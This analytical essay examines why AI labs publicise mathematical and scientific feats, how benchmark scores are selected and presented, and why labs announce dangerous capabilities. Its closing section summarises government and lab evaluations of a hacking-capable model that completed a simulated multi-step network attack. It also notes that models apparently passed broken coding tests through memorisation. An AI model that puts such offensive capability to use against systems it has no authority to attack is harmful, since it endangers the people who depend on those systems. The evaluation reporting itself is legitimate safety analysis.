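Investors have the most to learn from these feats, because they are paying for models that don't exist yet and that they can't try. OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing its fluid result, saying it wanted to inform the world about "what to expect from upcoming models". It had also previewed an experimental model in July 2025, when the model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI had no plans to release that model in the following months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Some previews have been closer to the product.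 Around the end of July 2026, OpenAI published work by an internal version of Astra that solved or made substantial progress on ten open problems, and it began to release GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

Business buyers can run their own trials, and a bank learns more from testing a model on its own code for a week than from hearing that the model proved a theorem. A feat might matter to a buyer choosing a supplier for several years, since it suggests that the supplier will remain among the leading labs. But the way a lab achieves a feat can put buyers off. After the fluid result, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the question of whether labs now compete with their own customers. That question matters to a drug company with unpublished compounds.

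Researchers looking for a job can infer from these feats how good a company's internal models are, how much compute they might get to use, and whether the company lets people work on problems that interest them. A mathematician would probably find working on a famous problem with ten thousand agents more attractive than working on a billing system. This is an inference from what researchers tend to want, and hiring figures that could test it are not public.

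On 23 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system, Amodei cited the discovery to the UN Security Council and predicted profound progress against old diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. A government that expects cures from AI may be more willing to permit data centres and slower to restrict training. By contrast, the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics from some mathematicians, warns policymakers of a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what products can do and calls for public computing infrastructure as an alternative, The Next Web reports.

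### The ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice-president who led its science group, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the answers. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had promoted the result, accepted that the solutions came from the existing literature.

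GPT-5 was on sale at the time, so customers could use the ability it had actually shown. Finding an obscure paper that answers a question in different terminology is useful to mathematicians, but it is much weaker evidence of a strong model than ten new proofs would have been, because less capable models can also search the literature. The false claim did not last long because the person who kept the list could see what had happened.

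OpenAI later produced a genuine result on an Erdős problem. In May 2026 one of its models found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (Math Scholar, *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof came from an unreleased model and has already inspired further work. The same post promotes an offer of free ChatGPT access for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians.

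### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them constantly. Nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and still in training, ran as groups of cooperating agents. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others that it doesn't. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other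 Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents.

The Navier–Stokes solution took about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI tried. At the public price of OpenAI's best available model, the solution would cost $6–10 million and the whole effort $15–20 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

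Rivalry clearly played a part. OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Altman said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too." The people behind the rumours were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked on related problems for almost a year using both Claude and OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper but not Alpöge, because Alpöge works for a competitor.

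Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it, but it can't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models. If that happened, the proof would be slightly weaker evidence of the model's ability to find new ideas. Mathematicians had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and two people using commercially available AI tools had come close. The feat is still strong evidence of a capable model, but weaker than if the problem had looked hopeless in August.

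A computer did much of the checking. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, which was just going on sale, to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The code ran without errors, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code and the paper differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the written proof does, so a successful check of the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*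 (2026). The answer is probably correct, but the 166-page written proof remains unconfirmed.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. This model was not for sale either. OpenAI said it was working on a responsible release but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

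OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but one day is too short for anyone to read hundreds of research papers. At that point about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and the rest needed human readers to check them.

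OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes the release much more informative. When it announced its ten results in the summer, it had put the cost of each at less than $2,000, and Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that nobody knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Benchmark scores have the same gap when a lab reports only its best ones. In the signalling model, outsiders need to know both the cost of an attempt and its chance of success. From the October figures, they could estimate that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation and that every hundred problems produced around nine groups of results.

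They could not check either figure. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although its advisers had recommended disclosing both. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim that single agents solved these problems from single prompts as unverified until others can repeat it with the model. Investors and customers care mostly about how OpenAI got the proofs, and its account of that could be wrong even if the proofs are right.

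OpenAI became more secretive later that month. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem and a foundation of particle physics. OpenAI convened five outside physicists, who accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. The code is about a million lines long. OpenAI had still not shared the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

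### Anthropic's enzyme system

Results in biology are harder to check than those in mathematics. Anthropic set up a laboratory in the spring of 2026, and its first discovery came from a search through a DNA database. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a gene for this enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

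Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic acknowledged that nobody knows what the system does and that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so only the repeats and the extra protein were new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. When Anthropic announced the discovery, other scientists had not reviewed its paper. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but Anthropic released that comment itself.

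Days later a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery independently. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he said Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The Copenhagen account makes the biology more credible, because a second team had evidently found much the same thing. A Stanford team had also described a comparable but distinct system. But the Copenhagen account makes the claim about Claude less certain. If the Copenhagen data reached the model through training or some other route, the agents may have recognised something people had already found. Anthropic's records of the search and of its training data could help settle this, but outsiders can't inspect them. Until someone does, the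 discovery is reasonable evidence that Claude can search DNA databases very quickly, but rather weak evidence that it can make discoveries alone.

Anthropic was selling Claude, including its Claude Science product for researchers, rather than the enzyme system. Six days earlier it had published another result from Claude Science, in which an internal model made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times faster on average. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announced that the improved code would be free for anyone to use. The speedup is a less exciting signal than the enzyme but a more reliable one, because other laboratories can measure it themselves.

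### What investors reacted to

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, eight weeks after the enzyme announcement. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the original range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion before fees in the largest IPO on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97, 17% above the IPO price. US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

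Valuations in the weeks before the sale give a better idea of what investors cared about. The Paypers (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances later that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, and investors began discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, with some considering $1.1 trillion.

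The final price is hard to compare with those estimates. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares that staff and others may receive later. The Paypers does not specify which count the earlier estimates used, so the sale may have confirmed the lower estimates or exceeded them.

The two reported cuts followed financial information and a market fall. Revenue growth is also the main reason the reports give for why people bought, and The Paypers names demand for Claude Code in particular. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought some buyers simply didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. A sceptical investor called Anthropic "a one-trick pony" that had to become profitable soon. Funds that track share indexes might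 buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, but their purchases don't depend on what Claude discovers. None of the investors and analysts quoted in these reports mentions a mathematical proof or an enzyme.

Any link from demonstrations to Anthropic's valuation is therefore an inference. Feats may have contributed to the high estimates of early October, when investors had not yet seen full accounts. Signalling theory would predict this, because a signal matters most when people lack better information. For the same reason, feats should matter less to investors now that Anthropic publishes quarterly results.

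OpenAI is still private, so feats may matter more to its investors. It plans to list in 2027 and is reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In October it was trying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts that month and announced the Yang–Mills result on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. It may have chosen the timing to impress investors, or it may have had a new model that had just become good at mathematics. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI stressed in its pitch that revenue had grown faster since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a model release impresses investors mainly once it brings in sales.

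Share prices could not show a small effect. NPR estimated that the whole Millennium effort cost $15–20 million, which a 0.0016% rise in OpenAI's target valuation would cover. So the effort would have been a sensible investment even if it persuaded very few people.

### Publicity and knowledge

A result can be good publicity and still contribute to knowledge. The education in Spence's example may be pure waste, but a correct proof is useful whatever the motive behind it. Academic mathematicians also like fame and race each other to results, and their theorems are still valued. Dallas Albritton, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who was not involved in the work, said of the Navier–Stokes problem that "it is a huge deal to know the answer", according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Edward Witten, who helped write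 the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the proof of that problem a "very important milestone", although he doubted that it would change how physicists work.

The motive does, however, affect what a lab leaves undone. A result can serve as a signal if it is true, hard and famous, but mathematicians also want to understand why it is true so that they can use the ideas elsewhere. Gómez-Serrano said the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" without serious rewriting. Buckmaster says OpenAI's haste forced him to publish his own results before they were ready. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their field. OpenAI has since promised clearer papers and money for workshops. It has also set up a group of mathematicians to advise on how it publishes results, but not on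 how fast it pursues them.

Signalling could also influence which problems a lab chooses. Mathematics is well suited to signalling because a computer can check a proof within hours and the famous problems have been public for decades. A treatment for a neglected disease might do far more good, but trials to show that it worked would take years, and few investors would have heard of the disease. Signalling theory makes this bias plausible, but a handful of cases can't establish it.

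So far the feats themselves have been cheap. The work on the Millennium problems cost $15–20 million, at most 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue in a single quarter, so it can't have displaced much other work. Most of the total cost was in training the model, and OpenAI will want to recover that from customers who need code and office work more than theorems.

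## How benchmark results are chosen and presented

Labs solve famous problems only occasionally, but they publish benchmark scores with almost every model. These scores let buyers compare models without trying each one. However, the lab often runs the tests itself, and it decides which results to advertise.

### The choices behind a score

A lab makes many choices when it presents benchmark results, starting with which tests to put at the top. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that launched the model in September 2026, opens with its scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems (98%), ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games (99.9%), and ExploitBench, a hacking test (100%). Weaker results appear only in the tables further down. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI also calls Astra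 "the best model for software engineering to date", although a Claude model beat it on three of the six coding tests in OpenAI's table, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Settings also affect scores. Users can make a model reason for longer before it answers, and OpenAI reports the highest score from any level of effort. For one coding test, it also gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid unrelated changes. OpenAI says it did not optimise these instructions for the test.

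The number of attempts a model is allowed can change its score considerably. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Both figures are accurate, and OpenAI put the lower one in its table.

A comparison can also mislead if the older model ran under worse conditions. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI lists Astra at 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 5.5%, a sevenfold gain. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit on the number of steps held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which reduces the gain to a little more than threefold. Readers who see only the table will miss this.

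### Testing ten variants and reporting one

Selection can inflate a score even if every result is honest. For example, a lab might test ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 70, and publish the best result. The variants' measured scores will still differ by chance, because some questions happen to suit one variant better than another. In this example, the chance errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

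Write Φ(z) for the probability that one result is no more than z standard deviations above the true score. The probability that all n results stay below that level is Φ(z)ⁿ. With φ for the normal curve itself, the average of the best result, in standard deviations above the true score, is

E(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

For ten variants this comes to about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, so the lab can expect to publish a score of about 73.1. A rival with a better model, whose true score is 72, will on average appear about a point behind if it runs only one test.

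| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess in points (standard deviation of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

In practice the variants usually differ in quality, so the top score often reflects a better model as well as luck. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten results will be about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that gap will come from a real difference in quality. Choosing the best variant is a sensible way to pick a product, but the published score is biased because the lab used the same result to make the choice. Testing the winner again on fresh questions would remove that bias.

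### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the contests between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that labs could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only one score. In early 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta's chosen variant reached second place, according to the paper's later conference version, but Meta released a different model for download. In a statement reproduced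 by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked variant to please human voters.

To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference was noise. That is true but does not answer the criticism, because a lab that publishes the better of two results benefits from this noise.

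Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, private testing gained roughly 100 points with ten variants in one part of the paper and 50 points with twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores would spread. By the formula above, the two figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points, which suggests a standard deviation closer to 11 if they are 95% ranges. Testing ten identical variants would then gain about 16 points. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

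The inflation from chance alone is therefore probably much closer to Arena's estimate than to 100 points. A gain of 11 points raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to less than 52%, which few users would notice. But it can move a model up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close, and labs advertise their rank. Willison also criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the unpublished scores, from which the public could have learned how good a lab's other attempts were.

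Both sides had something to gain. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has since built a business selling evaluations to customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew of The Information. The service's annualized revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and had more than tripled by June 2026, The Next Web (2026) reports.

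In 2025 Arena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional if the lab had tested more than ten variants. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar mark to any model the lab tested anonymously before release, until the model receives enough fresh votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Labs may still test multiple variants and withdraw them, and Arena still gives those results only to the lab. Fresh votes remove most of the bias from the final score, but a lab can attract publicity with the preliminary score.

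### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra had to rely on notes it chose to carry forward, roughly like a chess player who has to leave the room after every move and has only written notes to consult. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

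The harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. That score was the highest across six effort settings, but choosing the best added little because the six scores averaged 98.3%.

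OpenAI publicised the 99.9% and left the 62.7% off its launch page. Its table puts 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage without a caveat, but later acknowledged the problem in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

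OpenAI reasonably argued that customers can use the features in its harness, so a test without them may understate the performance customers will get. ARC Prize treats one harness as a comparison of models under identical conditions and the other as a test of how well a model works with its maker's own tools. It now reports both results, with labels.

Astra's improvement over Sol is very large with either harness. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) implies that Sol would score in the twenties with the better harness if its score also tripled.

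The comparison with Anthropic is less certain. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the Strands harness. Because this is a vendor's claim about its own product, it deserves little weight until ARC Prize or someone else confirms it. If the claim is right, most of the gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from the software around the models. Astra still had a substantial lead in the Standard harness, where it scored about twice as high as Opus 5.

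### OpenAI withdraws its support for two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of model launches.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. These flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full set, so a model with no inside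 knowledge could hardly score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which means those problems were in their training data. Flawed tests lowered scores and memorisation raised them, so the total was hard to interpret.

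OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it was also unreliable. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

These numbers also mean the top score included some undeserved passes. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of the broken tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

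To its credit, OpenAI was correcting measures that had made its own products look good. It may also have had commercial reasons. The Decoder suggests that leaked answers can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of companies that make open models. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the first test, because the top score had risen by only six points in six months and a lab could no longer gain much of a lead on it. But OpenAI published its methods and many examples, so readers don't have to trust its motives to accept the findings. It also uses such scores in its own safety decisions, where an inflated score could do real damage.

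### Which uses the launch pages emphasise

The results tables on Astra's launch page contain 40 rows. The count below includes each row once, even if two rows are versions of the same test. The categories follow OpenAI's headings, except that computer use counts as office work, the academic and science tests go under their subjects, and tests of broad ability have their own category.

| Use | Rows | Rows with another lab's score | Examples |
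|---|---|---|---|
| Office and professional work | 9 | 8 | AutomationBench, OSWorld 2.0 |
| Coding | 6 | 6 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE |
| Safety | 6 | 1 | False claims, exceeding authorised limits |
| Science | 5 | 2 | GPQA Diamond, GeneBench Pro |
| Cyber | 5 | 3 | ExploitBench, SRE-Bench |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Health | 1 | 1 | HealthBench Professional |
| Education | 0 | 0 | None |
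| Broad ability | 7 | 5 | ARC-AGI-3, Humanity's Last Exam |

OpenAI's tables have 15 rows for office work and coding, which bring in much of the labs' business revenue, and seven for science, mathematics and health. But the three scores at the top of the page are for mathematics, puzzles and hacking. OpenAI apparently uses spectacular results to attract attention and the tables to show business customers what they can buy.

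Anthropic's emphasis is similar. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opens with coding and "knowledge work", and notes that another Anthropic model is better at cybersecurity. Anthropic's earlier launch page for Opus 4.6 introduces the results by calling the model industry-leading in coding, computer use, tool use, search and finance.

The table shows what OpenAI chose to emphasise, not how much training went into each use. Mathematics has one row, even though OpenAI has spent millions of dollars on famous problems. Education may be missing simply because it is hard to test, since it can take months to find out whether a pupil has learned more.

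Score changes between models give slightly more evidence about training. From Sol to Astra, the score on AutomationBench rose from 18.1% to 41.4% and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 37.3% to 57.9%. Scores on the four tests in OpenAI's science and health table rose by only 0.4 to 4.8 points. This could mean that biology and medicine had a lower priority, but points on different tests aren't comparable, and two of the coding scores rose by less than two points. The score on Terminal-Bench Science, a separate test of scientific workflows, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, though some of that increase may come from better coding and computer use.

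### Whether tests steer training

If labs train for the tests whose results they publish, uses of AI that have no prominent test could lose resources as well as publicity. OpenAI acknowledges part of this mechanism in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where it writes that flawed evaluations can end up "affecting research priorities".

To test how effective such training can be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that differed only in how much came from Chatbot Arena: none, 30% or 70%. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with another small model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over. Arena objected that the experiment doesn't show the same gain with human voters, because an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers. The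 experiment is still good evidence that a lab can raise a model's score on a particular style of test without making the model better in general.

It is harder to establish whether labs do this on a large scale. Meta's customised model is a clear case of tuning for a leaderboard, and Arena gives labs conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. But customer demand may shape both the benchmarks and the training. Companies pay for coding agents, so a lab would train for coding and advertise its coding scores even if SWE-bench didn't exist. Benchmarks probably influence final tuning and the choice between model variants more than they influence how a lab divides most of its compute.

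Creating a respected test for a neglected use might still be an inexpensive way to attract some effort to it, particularly if rival labs began to publish their scores. It would work best where a good score reflects real usefulness. A tutoring test that rewarded pleasant explanations could lead labs to build models that pupils like but learn little from.

### What independent evaluators can correct

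An outside evaluator can run every model under the same conditions, use questions that the labs haven't seen and publish results that a lab would prefer to omit. ARC Prize did much of this with Astra. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a uniform setup for all models. To check the setup, CAIS reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding agent. This is useful evidence that OpenAI ran the test as described, but it doesn't fix the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

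Keeping test questions secret helps to prevent models from memorising them, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The problem is worse when the lab owns the test. OpenAI labels eight of Astra's 40 results as internal, including four of the six safety results, so readers have to trust the company's questions as well as its scoring.

Evaluators also have little control over how labs use their findings. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". In its own article, ARC Prize adds that the games lack real-world complexity and that it is not claiming Astra has reached general intelligence.

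Selection inside the lab is the hardest part to correct. An evaluator can retest the released model to remove the luck from its score, but usually can't tell how many variants the lab tried or which tests it left out. Labs could disclose both. Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. This would make private testing on Arena less attractive, but some labs might then do more of it on their own computers, where outsiders wouldn't see the results.

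## Publicising dangerous capabilities

Companies rarely advertise that their products could do serious harm. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone, and in September OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra. Attackers and defenders both want this skill, because they have to find a flaw in a program before they can exploit or repair it. Security teams can therefore also learn from such a warning how they could use the model.

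In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passages of text, saying that people could use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Two computer science graduates had built a comparable model by August. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the danger may never have been great. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time and wasn't trying to sell GPT-2, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019.

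### Duty, head start or marketing

One explanation for why labs publicise dangerous capabilities is a duty to warn. A lab learns what its model can do before anyone else, and people can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. Anthropic made this case when it announced its hacking model in *Project Glasswing* (2026), arguing that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

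Another explanation for the publicity is that defenders need time with the model before attackers get something similar. Anthropic says it is giving defenders a "head start", and OpenAI talks about a "defender's window". On this view, the publicity is useful because it persuades managers to find time for repairs they would otherwise postpone.

Sam Altman has offered a less flattering explanation. In April he called Anthropic's warnings "clearly incredible marketing" and compared them to building a bomb and then announcing that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, but his argument could still be right.

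A lab can sincerely believe a warning and also know that it will attract customers. Still, the three explanations predict different behaviour.

| | Duty to warn | Head start for defenders | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | As soon as the evidence is good, even if it hurts sales | Before general release and before rivals catch up | Close to a launch or a sale of shares |
| Outside checks | The lab invites them, so that people believe the warning | Useful, but repairs matter more | The lab avoids tests that might deflate its claims |
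| Access | No clear prediction, since a lab can warn without releasing anything | First to those whose systems most people rely on, then wider | To rich or famous customers |
| Pricing | No clear prediction | Free or cheap for defenders who can't pay | As much as customers will bear, perhaps after a free trial |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. At launch, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

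The best outside check came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

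Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The evaluation supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, but it doesn't test the claim about every major operating system.

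Anthropic also made that claim partly checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, for each report of a flaw that nobody had yet repaired. Once the full report is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the report in April. A company that was bluffing would be risking later embarrassment. The maintainers of three of the affected programs had already released fixes, including one for a 27-year-old flaw.

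Anthropic's willingness to be checked is evidence against the cynical version of the marketing explanation, in which the danger is mostly invented, but not against Altman's version, since a company can use a real danger to sell its product. Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June and expanded access to Mythos Preview the next day. That timing doesn't settle whether the motive was marketing, because a lab growing this fast is nearly always close to a launch, a funding round or a share sale.

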